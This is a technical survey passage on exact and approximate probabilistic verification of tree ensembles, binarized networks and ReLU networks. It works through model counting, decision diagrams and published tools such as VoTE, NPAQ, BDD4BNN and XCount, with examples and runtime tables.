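A forest can be hard to verify even if every tree makes only a single test, on a binary feature that no other tree uses. Tree $i$ contributes $w_i$ votes if its feature is 1 and none if it is 0, and the forest accepts when the total reaches a threshold. For example, suppose five trees have votes worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the threshold is 10. The forest accepts 10 of the 32 possible inputs, so if all inputs are equally likely, the acceptance probability is 10/32, or about 0.31.

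The five trees have 15 votes in total, so an input passes exactly when it misses at most 5 of them. The 10 passing inputs therefore correspond to the 10 ways of choosing items with weights 1 to 5 that fit into a knapsack with capacity 5. Counting such selections is #P-complete in general, meaning it is #P-hard but no harder than model counting. This makes the probability of reaching a threshold hard to compute, even though the average vote total is easy to compute by adding the trees' averages.

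When the votes are small whole numbers, a dynamic programme avoids going through all the inputs. It keeps a list with the number of inputs that produce each possible total, and updates the list one tree at a time:

$$c_i(s) = c_{i-1}(s) + c_{i-1}(s - w_i).$$

Here $c_i(s)$ is the number of settings of the first $i$ features with total $s$. The list starts with a single 1 at total zero, and counts for negative totals are zero. After all five trees the counts are:

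| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries from 10 upwards add up to 10. If feature $i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ instead of 1/2, the two terms get the weights $1 - p_i$ and $p_i$, and the list holds probabilities instead of counts.

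The number of steps is about the number of trees times the largest total, so a hundred trees with votes up to 5 need about 50,000 steps. But trained trees usually have decimal values at their leaves, which the programme must multiply by a power of ten to treat as whole numbers. With values up to 1 and three decimal places, a hundred trees have 100,001 possible totals, which is still easy. Each further decimal place makes the number of possible totals about ten times larger, and at the roughly 16 digits of ordinary floating point the computation is infeasible. Rounding the leaf values makes it feasible again, but the result is then exact only for the rounded forest.

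The programme also requires that no two trees use the same feature. When trees share features, their votes are no longer independent, and counting is hard even if each tree has one vote. An example is the rule "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)". One small tree can test $a$ and $b$, another can test $b$ and $c$, and a third always votes yes. The majority vote is then yes exactly when the rule holds, which happens for 3 of the 8 inputs. Any rule of this form with $k$ alternatives can be turned into a forest in the same way, with one tree for each alternative and $k-1$ trees that always vote yes. Counting the inputs that satisfy such rules is #P-hard even if each alternative has only two conditions, so exact verification is hard even for forests whose trees have at most three leaves.

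*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) places this result in a wider theory of how hard it is to explain a model's predictions. One task it classifies is to compute, with some features fixed, the share of settings of the other features that leave the prediction unchanged. That share is an exact probability under a uniform prior, with the fixed values as the precondition. Computing it takes polynomial time for one tree and is #P-complete for an ensemble of trees. The ensemble problems studied in the paper remain hard even when the trees have constant size. With a fixed number of trees, the share can be computed in polynomial time, for the reason given above, but the exponent grows with the number of trees. For linear models, such as the weighted vote in the example, the task is #P-complete even for a single model, so limiting the number of models does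 not help.

### Enumerating the regions of a real forest

One has to measure how many of the possible leaf combinations occur in a trained forest. In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani present VoRF, a tool that lists every combination that occurs. It starts with a box that covers the whole input space and a running output of zero. The first tree splits this box into one piece per leaf and adds each leaf's value to the output of its piece. The second tree then splits each of these pieces further, and so on through the forest. VoRF drops a piece as soon as it is empty. Each piece left after the last tree is a box, stored with the forest's output for inputs in that box.

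In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) extended the tool to gradient boosting machines and renamed it VoTE. A gradient boosting machine adds up the outputs of trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. When a test cuts a box in two, VoTE now explores the smaller part first, because that part is more likely to turn out empty soon.

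Both tools are yes/no verifiers and stop at the first box that violates the property. To compute a probability, they would have to go through every box, but the only extra work would be multiplying the sides of each one. The most relevant runtimes are therefore from cases where VoTE went through the entire input space without finding a violation. This happened when Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked, on an ordinary desktop computer, that boosted models for predicting vehicle collisions from six inputs always output probabilities between 0 and 1.

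| Depth | 20 trees | 25 trees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 10 | 260 seconds | 917 seconds |
| 15 | 2,910 seconds | 8,750 seconds |

Adding five trees multiplies the time by 3 to 4.5. If every further five trees multiplied it by 3.5, a model with 100 trees of depth 10 would take thousands of years. The true figure is probably lower, because the number of regions grew more slowly with each tree that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added. Even so, forests with hundreds of trees look infeasible for this method unless the trees share most of their thresholds.

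Random forests had many more regions than boosted models with the same number and depth of trees. One likely reason is that by default CatBoost, the library used to train the boosted models, uses the same test at every node on a level. A tree of depth 10 then has only 10 different thresholds, whereas an ordinary tree can have 1,023.

For random forests on the collision problem, the published times are for a more limited task, which was to check that small input changes do not alter the prediction at any of 3,000 test points. With 25 trees of depth 20, this took VoRF 5,499 seconds and VoTE 2,520 seconds, so VoTE averaged less than a second per point. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained forests of the same size on noisy copies of the data, the check took 53,387 seconds, or nearly 15 hours. The noise had made the trees fuller, with fewer branches that ended early, so forests of the same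 nominal size differed in checking time by a factor of about 20.

Enumeration worked only for small forests on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels as inputs. With trees of depth 10, the tool could list the regions of forests with up to four trees, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. With so many pixels, two trees seldom test the same one, so few combinations of leaves, one from each tree, are impossible for an input to reach. Four trees of depth 10 have up to $2^{40}$ combinations, about a trillion, and a fifth tree can multiply that by 1,024.

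VoTE could handle the same models when only a window of 5 by 5 pixels could change. Checking the test images this way took 1,552 seconds for 25 trees of depth 20, and about as long for a boosted model with 300 trees of depth 5. A verifier could therefore plausibly compute the exact probability that noise in a small patch changes the prediction for a given image, but it could not compute the probability that the forest outputs "7" over all images.

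According to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), VoTE can handle general properties, but the number of regions limits it. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes a later version that avoids some of the splitting by passing a box on to the next tree only if the check on that box is still inconclusive. In a majority vote of 25 trees, once 13 trees agree on a box, the verifier can add the probability of the whole box without splitting it further. This loses no accuracy because the remaining trees cannot change the result.

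### Merging regions with decision diagrams

Listing every region separately also repeats a lot of work. In the weighted vote, an input that collects only the 3 and one that collects the 1 and the 2 both total 3 after three trees. The rest of the calculation is the same for both, so the dynamic programme treats them as one case. A decision diagram applies this idea to general forests. It is a decision tree in which different paths can lead to the same node, so it stores each repeated part only once.

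Once the diagram exists, calculating probabilities takes little computation if the features are independent and no path tests a feature twice. The verifier starts at the end nodes, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse", and works upwards. Each node's value is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the probabilities of the possible answers to its test, and the value at the top is the acceptance probability. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives theoretical support for preferring this form, showing that under standard assumptions the three explanation tasks it studies are strictly easier for diagrams of this kind with yes/no features than for ReLU networks.

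Building the diagram is the computationally demanding part. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) shows this by building two representations of the same forests. The first is a circuit of "and" and "or" operations that sorts the trees' votes. Its basic part takes two votes $a$ and $b$ and outputs "$a$ or $b$" followed by "$a$ and $b$", which puts a yes ahead of a no. When all the votes are sorted, the middle one is yes exactly if at least half of the trees voted yes. The second is a decision graph, a diagram that may test a feature again on a path, but only among the values still possible there. The upward pass still works because the verifier can use conditional probabilities at the repeated test.

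The table shows some of the two-class forests. Their trees have depth at most 4, and the sizes are averages over the two classes.

| Data set | Features | Trees | Nodes in plain circuit | Nodes in decision graph | Seconds to build the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 3,080 | 1,783 | 14 |
| phoneme | 5 | 64 | 1,849 | 46,577 | 288 |
| magic | 10 | 32 | 1,001 | 437,864 | 502 |
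| twonorm | 20 | 10 | 299 | 195,235 | 74 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 |

Each plain circuit took about a tenth of a second to build, and its size depends mainly on the size of the forest. But nobody knows a fast way to count the inputs that satisfy it. Counting is easy with the decision graph, but for the ionosphere data the graph is about 2,000 times larger than the circuit. A hundred trees on four features compress into a graph smaller than the circuit, while 16 shallow trees on 34 features need more than half a million nodes.

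How far exact methods get depends on more than the number of features. For three data sets with nine or ten binary features, Ji and Darwiche compressed forests of 100 trees, with nearly 3,000 nodes per forest, into graphs of fewer than 50 nodes. Such data sets have at most 1,024 different inputs, and the forests had evidently learned simple rules. Ji and Darwiche compiled forests with at least 50 trees for 12 of 19 data sets. They built the graphs to explain individual decisions and did not compute probabilities, but with independent features this would take one extra pass through the graph and add little to the compilation time. For forests with more than two classes, the method first produces several graphs per class, whose conditions must all hold at once. Merging these graphs took between 0.1 and 125 seconds.

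### Exact counting on boosted trees

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested exact counters on a larger scale, with 3,194 problems from ten data sets. The models were boosted ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. Such a model has up to 6,300 tests, but many of them repeat. On the Adult data set, which has 14 features, the largest model had 712 different thresholds. That still allows up to about $10^{24}$ cells, too many to visit one by one.

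Their problems concern sensitivity to a chosen feature, such as age or sex. They count the cells from which crossing one threshold of that feature changes the model's output by more than a fixed amount. In their small example, two features with two thresholds each give nine cells, two of which are sensitive. The fraction of cells that are sensitive can differ greatly from the probability that an input falls in one. If both features were uniform between 0 and 10, the two sensitive cells would have a combined probability of 0.08, although they make up 22% of the cells. An exact probabilistic verifier would have to weight each cell by its probability.

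Naik and colleagues compared their tool, XCount, with a single large decision diagram and two general model counters, Ganak and ApproxMC. Each method had 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem.

| Method | Result | Problems solved, of 3,194 |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision diagram | exact | 153 |
| Ganak | exact | 721 |
| ApproxMC | approximate | 579 |
| XCount | approximate | 1,552 |

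The best exact method solved 23% of the problems, and even it was not fully exact, because Naik and colleagues kept only three decimal places of each leaf value. XCount, an approximate method, solved more than twice as many, but it finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds. Its counts are meant to lie within 10% of the true value at 90% confidence.

Most of XCount's advantage seems to come from how it divides the problem rather than from approximation. In a separate test on 509 problems from the Adult data, the single diagram solved 68, a version of XCount that divides the problem but counts exactly solved 289, and the full approximate version solved 345. XCount fixes the chosen feature just below and just above one threshold, removes the unreachable branches, and subtracts the two versions of each tree. A tree that does not use this threshold is the same in both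 versions and cancels out, so the diagram only has to represent the trees that do. This shortcut does not work for computing the probability that the model accepts an input, because that probability depends on the output of every tree.

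## How far do exact methods get on binarized networks?

A neuron in a binarized network takes a vote among its inputs, like a forest in which every tree has one vote. Because all weights and signals are +1 or −1, the verifier counts the network inputs that satisfy the property, or sums their probabilities if they are not equally likely, instead of integrating over regions.

Most data first have to be converted into bits. Baluta and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to 10 by 10 pixels and made every pixel black or white. They described each person in the Adult census data with 66 bits. Race has five categories and takes three bits, so three of the eight bit patterns have no meaning. The precondition has to exclude those patterns, or the count would include invalid inputs.

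### A neuron as a threshold

A neuron with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and constant $b$ outputs +1 (it fires) if $w \cdot x + b \geq 0$. Each product $w_i x_i$ is +1 if the input agrees with its weight and −1 if it does not. If $a$ of the $n$ inputs agree, the sum is $a - (n - a) = 2a - n$, so the neuron fires exactly when

$$a \geq t, \qquad t = \left\lceil \frac{n - b}{2} \right\rceil.$$

Logicians call a condition of the form "at least $t$ of these are true" a cardinality constraint. A neuron with five inputs and $b = 0$ has $t = 3$. Whatever its weights are, it fires on

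$$\binom{5}{3} + \binom{5}{4} + \binom{5}{5} = 10 + 5 + 1 = 16$$

of the 32 possible inputs. If the input bits are independent but not equally likely, the dynamic programme for weighted votes gives the probability in about $n^2$ steps. Every vote counts one, so the decimal places that made the programme slow for forests do not arise.

Trained networks usually rescale the sum before comparing it with zero, a step called batch normalization. The rescaling uses real numbers, but they only move the threshold or reverse the inequality. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, a neuron with three inputs and weights of +1 fires when $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \geq -0.87$, which means $a \geq 1.065$, where $a$ is the number of inputs equal to +1. Since $a$ is a whole number, rounding the threshold up to 2 doesn't change when the neuron fires.

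At the output layer, the verifier determines whether the network scores "3" above "7" by comparing two sums over the last hidden layer. Neurons to which both classes give the same weight cancel out. The rest count equally, so the comparison is again a threshold on the number of agreements.

### Turning a neuron into clauses

Most model counters accept only clauses. The five-input neuron can be translated directly into 20 of them. When it fires, at most two inputs disagree, so any three inputs include one that agrees. This gives ten clauses, one for each set of three. Conversely, any three agreeing inputs make the neuron fire, which gives ten more. The same translation needs about $2 \times 10^{29}$ clauses for a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50.

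Extra variables avoid this explosion. A sorting circuit, like the one for a forest's votes, moves all the agreements to the front, and the neuron fires if position $t$ holds an agreement. Baluta and colleagues chose this encoding, in which the number of clauses per neuron grows as $n \log^2 t$. It grows as $n^2$ in an encoding based on decision diagrams and as $n$ in one based on binary addition. The formulas are still long, with up to about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses for networks with at most 51,410 parameters.

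The extra variables can also make the count too high. Suppose a circuit sorts two inputs and the formula requires the second output to be true, which means both inputs must be true. The short form of the encoding leaves the first output free to be true or false. This doesn't affect a satisfiability solver, but a counter finds two solutions where only one setting of the inputs qualifies. Baluta and colleagues therefore count distinct settings of the input bits, ignoring the other variables, and prove that this gives the right number for their encoding.

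Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, made the formulas smaller by sharing partial sums between neurons. Suppose two neurons in a layer have weights (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1). Their first three weights are the same, so the formula can compute that part of the sum once and use it for both. This rarely works with real-valued weights, because they are almost never equal, but two neurons with random binary weights have the same weight on about half their inputs. Finding even the single best set of neurons and inputs to share is NP-hard, so Cheng and colleagues use a greedy search.

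Cheng and colleagues tested sharing on yes/no questions, such as whether any image scores highly for two different traffic signs. For a network with 2,352 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the solver ran out of memory on all four questions without sharing, but answered each in under ten minutes with it. On smaller networks, sharing often halved the time, although it lengthened one proof from 31 minutes to 41. They did no counting, and a model counter might gain less from sharing.

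### Counting is #P-hard with one hidden layer

Counting the inputs that a binarized network accepts is easy for one neuron but #P-hard with a single hidden layer. Baluta and colleagues prove the hardness result by turning any formula made of clauses into such a network. Each clause becomes a hidden neuron connected to the variables in that clause, with weight +1 for a plain variable and −1 for a negated one. The neuron has threshold 1, so it fires if at least one part of the clause is true. The output neuron has weight +1 for each of the $n$ clause neurons and threshold $n$, so it fires only if they all fire. The network therefore accepts an input exactly when the input satisfies every clause.

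The formula "($p$ or not $q$) and ($q$ or not $p$)" has two solutions. In the corresponding network, the first hidden neuron has weight +1 for $p$ and −1 for $q$, and fires unless $p$ is false and $q$ is true. The second has the opposite weights and fires unless $p$ is true and $q$ is false. Both fire only when $p$ and $q$ are equal, so the network accepts two inputs.

The published proof needs two small repairs. It sets the constant $b$ to $m$ for an OR neuron with $m$ inputs, but the neuron's sum is never below $-m$, so it always fires. Setting $b = m - 1$ gives the intended gate. The construction also creates a separate input for each occurrence of a variable. For "($p$ or $q$) and ($r$ or not $p$)", the network has four inputs and accepts 9 of the 16 combinations, but the formula has only 4 solutions. Adding the requirement that both copies of $p$ be equal to the property makes the counts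 match.

The network has only one more neuron than the formula has clauses, so a fast exact verifier for such networks could quickly count the solutions of any formula, which nobody expects to be possible. Approximating the count is also hard in the worst case, because an estimate within a fixed factor of the true count is zero exactly when the formula has no solutions, and therefore shows whether a solution exists.

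### NPAQ estimates the count

NPAQ, built by Baluta and colleagues, estimates the number of solutions to the formula using satisfiability solvers, which are often fast in practice even though their worst case is slow. Its counter adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each requires a randomly chosen set of input bits to contain an odd (or an even) number of ones, which removes about half of the solutions. When few solutions remain, the solver lists them all. If 13 are left after 20 constraints, the estimate is $13 \times 2^{20}$, or about 13.6 million. The counter repeats this with new constraints to make a large error less likely.

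With the settings in most of their experiments, the result is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% confidence. If the true count is 1,000, the guarantee allows any answer between 556 and 1,800, and up to one run in five may fall outside that range. For a property that nearly always holds, it is better to count the violations. If 5% of inputs violate the property, an estimate within the factor puts the violation rate between 2.8% and 9%, whereas applying the same factor to the other 95% would narrow the estimate very little.

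Baluta and colleagues trained 84 networks with one to three hidden layers, the largest with 200, 100 and 100 neurons. They wrote 1,056 formulas about these networks and gave each one 24 hours on one processor core with 4 gigabytes of memory. NPAQ finished 1,025 of them (97.1%). On three formulas they also tightened the error factor from 1.8 to 1.1, which took about 16 times as long and changed the estimates by at most about 10%.

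The success rate combines results from two very different kinds of problem. NPAQ finished 91 of the 96 formulas that have $2^{66}$ or $2^{96}$ possible inputs, too many for any program to check one by one. These formulas are used to measure how often changing a person's sex, race or marital status alters their predicted income, or how often a pattern planted in an image makes the network give a chosen answer.

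For the other 960 formulas, the task is to count the ways of changing up to five pixels of a given image that make the network misclassify it. These formulas account for 26 of the 31 failures, but each covers at most about 75 million inputs. A program that evaluates a million inputs a second, which is realistic for networks this small, would check 75 million inputs in 75 seconds and return the exact count.

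### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

An exact alternative is to turn the network into a decision diagram and count in one pass through it. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) starts with one small diagram per neuron. To test whether at least $t$ of $n$ inputs agree, a diagram only needs to track the number of agreements so far, so $t(n - t + 1)$ nodes are enough. That is 9 for the five-input neuron and 2,550 for one with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50.

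The tool joins the diagrams of all neurons in a layer, connects each layer to the next, and removes the hidden signals. This leaves one diagram per class, which depends only on the inputs. To save work, the tool handles only the signals that the previous layer can produce.

Joining the neurons makes the diagram large. After 20 inputs, one neuron's count of agreements can take at most 21 values. A diagram for a layer must track one count per neuron, so there can be up to $21^3 = 9{,}261$ combinations for three neurons. For five neurons the limit is about 4 million, more than the $2^{20}$ (about 1 million) possible settings of the inputs, so merging paths may no longer save anything.

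Zhang and colleagues compiled digit classifiers over their whole input space, with a limit of eight hours:

| Input pixels | Hidden neurons per layer | Nodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 288 | about 0 |
| 16 | 32 | 18,864 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 17,636 | 28 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 152,830,875 | 10,925 |
| 64 | 10 | not finished | over 28,800 |

The four networks that finished recognised only 12% to 29% of the digits, because so few pixels contain little information about a digit. The diagram also saves little time over enumerating every input. With 36 pixels there are about 69 billion inputs. A program handling a million a second would take 19 hours, compared with three hours for the diagram. With 16 pixels, enumeration would take less than a tenth of a second.

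The method does much better when it only has to consider images close to a given one. The next table shows the average time to compile all images that differ from the given one by at most a certain number of pixels. The first network takes 100-pixel images and has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The second takes 784-pixel images, has hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons, and recognises 88% of the digits. The enumeration times again assume a million images a second.

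| Changed pixels, at most | 100 pixels: diagram | 100 pixels: enumeration | 784 pixels: diagram | 784 pixels: enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 s | 0.005 s | 5.5 s | 0.3 s |
| 3 | 23 s | 0.2 s | 5.7 s | 80 s |
| 4 | 653 s | 4 s | 6.6 s | 4.4 hours |
| 5 | 17,399 s | 79 s | 12 s | 28 days |
| 6 | out of memory | 21 minutes | 238 s | 10 years |

Enumeration would have been faster at every distance for the smaller images, but for the larger ones the diagram covers about $3 \times 10^{14}$ images in four minutes. Layer width seems to matter more than the number of pixels. Widening the first hidden layer of the 784-pixel network from 30 to 50 neurons raises the average time at six changed pixels from 238 to 11,058 seconds, and one of the ten images exceeds the time limit.

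With these diagrams, Zhang and colleagues showed that for eight of the ten test images, changing up to six pixels never alters the answer of the 784-pixel network with the narrower first layer. The diagrams also show how many of the misclassified images the network assigns to each wrong class, which matters when some mistakes are worse than others.

A share of nearby images counts each image equally, so it can differ from the probability under realistic noise. Of the images that differ from the original in at most four of 100 pixels, 96% differ in exactly four. If each pixel flipped independently with 1% probability, usually no more than two would change. The diagram can handle this noise model too, but with 784 pixels, more than six would change about two thirds of the time, so most noisy images would fall outside the compiled region.

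Shih, Darwiche and Choi had earlier compiled binarized networks with a learning procedure that proposes a diagram, uses a satisfiability solver to look for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree, and corrects the diagram. According to Zhang and colleagues, producing a final diagram with $n$ nodes can take about $6n^2$ evaluations of single inputs, or 600 million for 10,000 nodes. The procedure took 403 seconds on a network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two classes, for images with up to six changed pixels. BDD4BNN took about three seconds on a slightly larger network.

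Zhang and colleagues also used their exact counts to check NPAQ on 120 robustness problems. Their tool finished all of them and was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ, which ran out of time on five. Of NPAQ's 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the guaranteed factor of 1.8 of the exact count. The guarantee is for at least 80%, but a counter that just meets it could easily fall this far short in 115 runs.

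For the 100-pixel network in the table, with up to two changed pixels, NPAQ counted 875 misclassified images on average and the diagrams gave 1,806. This discrepancy is harder to attribute to chance. The two tools may have encoded the network differently, or one of them may have a bug. Each problem covers only 5,051 images, so running the network on all of them would have shown which tool was right.

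### Checked proofs

When a problem is too large for enumeration, a tool can output a proof of its result for an independent program to check step by step. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built such a solver and checker. They formally verified the checker down to its machine code, so users do not have to trust the much more complicated solver. During development, the checks exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing would probably have missed.

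For each neuron, their solver counts how many inputs agree and how many are still undecided, instead of translating the neuron into clauses. In the five-input majority neuron, the output must be +1 once three inputs agree and −1 once three disagree. If the output has to be +1 and two inputs already disagree, the other three must agree. Jia and Rinard had used similar rules in an earlier solver, which did not produce proofs.

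Yang and colleagues first tested the method on yes/no questions, using the 125 of NPAQ's 960 robustness problems in which no misclassified image exists. Within 500 seconds per problem, they solved all 125 and checked the proofs of 124. The best clause-based method solved and checked 77. A solver that works with linear inequalities over bits solved 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 of the proofs in time. The new method was about 9 times faster than the clause-based one on problems that both certified.

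They then ran counters on all 960 problems. The following results are without proofs:

| Counter | Form of the neurons | Result | Problems solved, of 960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBCount | linear inequalities | exact | 0 |
| Ganak | clauses | exact | 424 |
| ApproxMC | clauses | approximate | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | linear inequalities | approximate | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | tallies | approximate | 868 |

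The best exact counter solved 44% of the problems, all of which are small enough to enumerate in about a minute. The table therefore shows how well general counters handle the formulas more than it shows what can be computed exactly. The 66-bit and 96-bit problems would test exact counters better, but Yang and colleagues did not include them.

When proofs were also required, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, the new counter returned checked results for 827 problems and the clause-based version for only 41. On the problems that both completed, the new counter was 218 times faster. Most of this gain comes from smaller certificates. A certificate records the value of every variable in the formula for each solution found, and encoding the problem in clauses adds a very large number of variables.

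The certified counts are still approximate, with the same factor of 1.8 and 80% confidence as in NPAQ. A certificate proves that the counter found every solution that remained after it added its parity constraints, and that it included no false ones. The confidence level also depends on those constraints having been chosen at random, which a proof about one run cannot show.

### More than two values

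Many networks on small devices use only a few bits for each weight and signal. Yang and colleagues list such quantized networks as future work. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods based on decision diagrams could handle only binarized networks, and that verifiers for networks with more bits relied on satisfiability solvers, which answer yes/no questions.

Larger weights alone would be manageable. A neuron with 100 two-valued inputs and whole-number weights from −7 to 7 has at most 701 possible totals, so its diagram needs up to 701 nodes per input instead of about 50. Neuron outputs with more possible values are a bigger obstacle. Ten binarized neurons can produce at most 1,024 combinations of outputs, while ten neurons with four-bit outputs can produce up to about $10^{12}$.

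## How far do exact methods get on ReLU networks?

A verifier can list the possible outputs of a layer in a binarized network, but a ReLU unit can output any non-negative number. For a ReLU network, the verifier therefore lists activation patterns and integrates over the polytope for each one. Exact solvers have handled about a hundred units this way, but only with three input variables and only in a small neighbourhood of one input point at a time.

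### The steps on a network of three units

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A network has three hidden units,

$$A = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \quad B = \max(0,\; x_1 - 0.5), \quad C = \max(0,\; x_2 + 1),$$

and accepts an input when $A - 2B + C > 1.5$. Three units have eight activation patterns.

The verifier first checks for units that cannot change state. The sum $x_2 + 1$ always lies between 1 and 2, so $C$ is always on and the verifier can replace it with $x_2 + 1$. The sums inside $A$ and $B$ can be positive or negative, so each of these units can be on or off, which leaves four patterns.

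It then discards patterns that no input produces. If $B$ is on, $x_1$ exceeds 0.5, so $x_1 + x_2$ does too, and $A$ must be on. The pattern with $A$ off and $B$ on is therefore empty. In a larger network, a linear program can check whether a pattern's inequalities can all hold at once. Solvers usually fix the state of one unit at a time and check the partial pattern after each step, because an empty partial pattern rules out every way of completing it. They can work through a deep network layer by layer, because fixing the states of the first layer makes the sums in the second layer linear functions of the input.

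Three patterns remain. In each, the condition for acceptance is a linear inequality, which cuts the region in two. The verifier integrates the density over the accepting part:

| $A$ | $B$ | Region | Accepts when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $x_1 + x_2 \leq 0.5$ | $x_2 > 0.5$ | 0 |
| on | off | $x_1 \leq 0.5$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$ | $x_1 + 2x_2 > 1$ | 5/16 |
| on | on | $x_1 > 0.5$ | $2x_2 > x_1$ | 5/16 |

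The network accepts with probability 5/8. To determine only whether it ever accepts, the verifier could stop at the second row without integrating.

### Fixing units with bound propagation

For a larger network, the verifier needs an automatic way to find the units that cannot change state. Bound propagation does this by giving each input an interval and passing the intervals through the network to compute lower and upper bounds on each unit's sum. A unit is always on if both bounds are positive and always off if both are negative.

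Morettin and colleagues extended this technique from networks to every model their encoding covers. Their verifier computes the bounds while it writes the formula, and when the bounds show whether an if-then-else condition holds, it writes only the branch that applies. For example, it omits a tree's test $x_1 \leq 0.3$ if the precondition keeps $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.5. The technique works best for local properties, whose preconditions confine the inputs to a small neighbourhood.

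The intervals are always correct, but they can be much too wide. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let two units compute $x + 1$ and $1 - x$. Each output lies between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic places their sum between 0 and 4, although the sum is always 2. A later unit that subtracts 1 from this sum is always on, but its interval runs from −1 to 3, which doesn't show whether the unit is on or off. The final probability is still correct because the solver later finds that the "off" case is empty, but this takes extra work.

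### Robustness near 100 test points

In their main experiment, Morettin and colleagues measured how likely a small disturbance is to change a classifier's decision. They compared a network with a forest of 20 density estimation trees. The network had three inputs, three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a test accuracy of 1.0, while the forest had an accuracy of 0.85. Each tree estimates how common an input is within a class, and the forest chooses the class with the larger total.

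For each of 100 test points, the precondition selected all inputs within a given radius of the point. The verifier checked whether the decision changes with probability above 0.1 among those inputs. The prior was a density estimation tree approximating three independent standard normal distributions. The machine had 28 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the mean time per test point in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets.

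| Radius | Network, without bound propagation | Network, with | Forest, without | Forest, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.91 (18.26) | 0.35 (1.33) | 0.88 (3.09) | 0.17 (0.07) |
| 0.05 | 83.85 (216.92) | 10.30 (39.07) | 31.80 (123.82) | 0.29 (0.58) |
| 0.1 | 275.62 (635.56) | 71.44 (225.05) | 229.86 (775.49) | 1.35 (4.38) |

Bound propagation made verification of the network 23 times faster at a neighbourhood radius of 0.01, but only about 4 times faster at 0.1. For the forest, the speedup rose from 5-fold to 170-fold over the same range. This is probably because each test in a tree compares a single input with a threshold. The input's interval is exact, so bound propagation removes every test whose threshold lies outside the neighbourhood. In the network, the intervals are loose and become looser with every layer.

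The standard deviations measure variation between test points, not timing error, and most are larger than the means because a few points took far longer than the rest. The next table separates the points by outcome for the network with bound propagation. A point is robust if no input in its neighbourhood changes the decision, nearly robust if the decision changes with probability below 0.1, and non-robust otherwise.

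| Radius | Outcome | Points | One problem (s) | 16 parts, random order (s) | 16 parts, sampled order (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | robust | 87 | 15.9 | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | nearly robust | 5 | 153.8 | 137.1 | 150.7 |
| 0.1 | non-robust | 8 | 624.0 | 394.4 | 468.8 |
| 0.15 | robust | 80 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| 0.15 | nearly robust | 12 | 749.0 | 612.7 | 656.6 |
| 0.15 | non-robust | 8 | 2,104.8 | 1,240.2 | 999.6 |
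| 0.2 | robust | 72 | 99.9 | 100.2 | 101.9 |
| 0.2 | nearly robust | 16 | 1,618.3 | 1,303.2 | 1,391.9 |
| 0.2 | non-robust | 12 | 5,066.9 | 3,651.1 | 2,744.0 |

At radius 0.1, eight non-robust points took 70% of the total time. The verifier integrates only over regions where the decision changes. A robust point has no such regions within the radius, so the verifier is in effect only checking whether one exists. Only 13 of the 100 points had a nonzero probability of a changed decision at radius 0.1, and 28 did at radius 0.2.

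The last two columns show an attempt to save time. The verifier splits the problem into up to 16 parts by fixing the outcomes of four conditions, such as whether a certain unit is on. It solves the parts one at a time and stops as soon as the violations found so far have a total probability above 0.1. It can order the parts randomly or by sampling to estimate how often each condition holds among the violating inputs.

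For non-robust points at radius 0.2, the sampled order reduced the mean time from 5,066.9 to 2,744.0 seconds. The standard deviations were large, at 3,249.8 and 1,768.4 seconds over only 12 points. Both runs used the same points, so the comparison is more reliable than this spread suggests, but the result may not hold for other networks. At radius 0.1, the random order was faster.

Stopping the verifier early saves time but shows only that the probability exceeds 0.1, not its exact value. For non-robust points at radius 0.2, finding the exact probability took 84 minutes on average, while showing that it exceeds 0.1 took 46.

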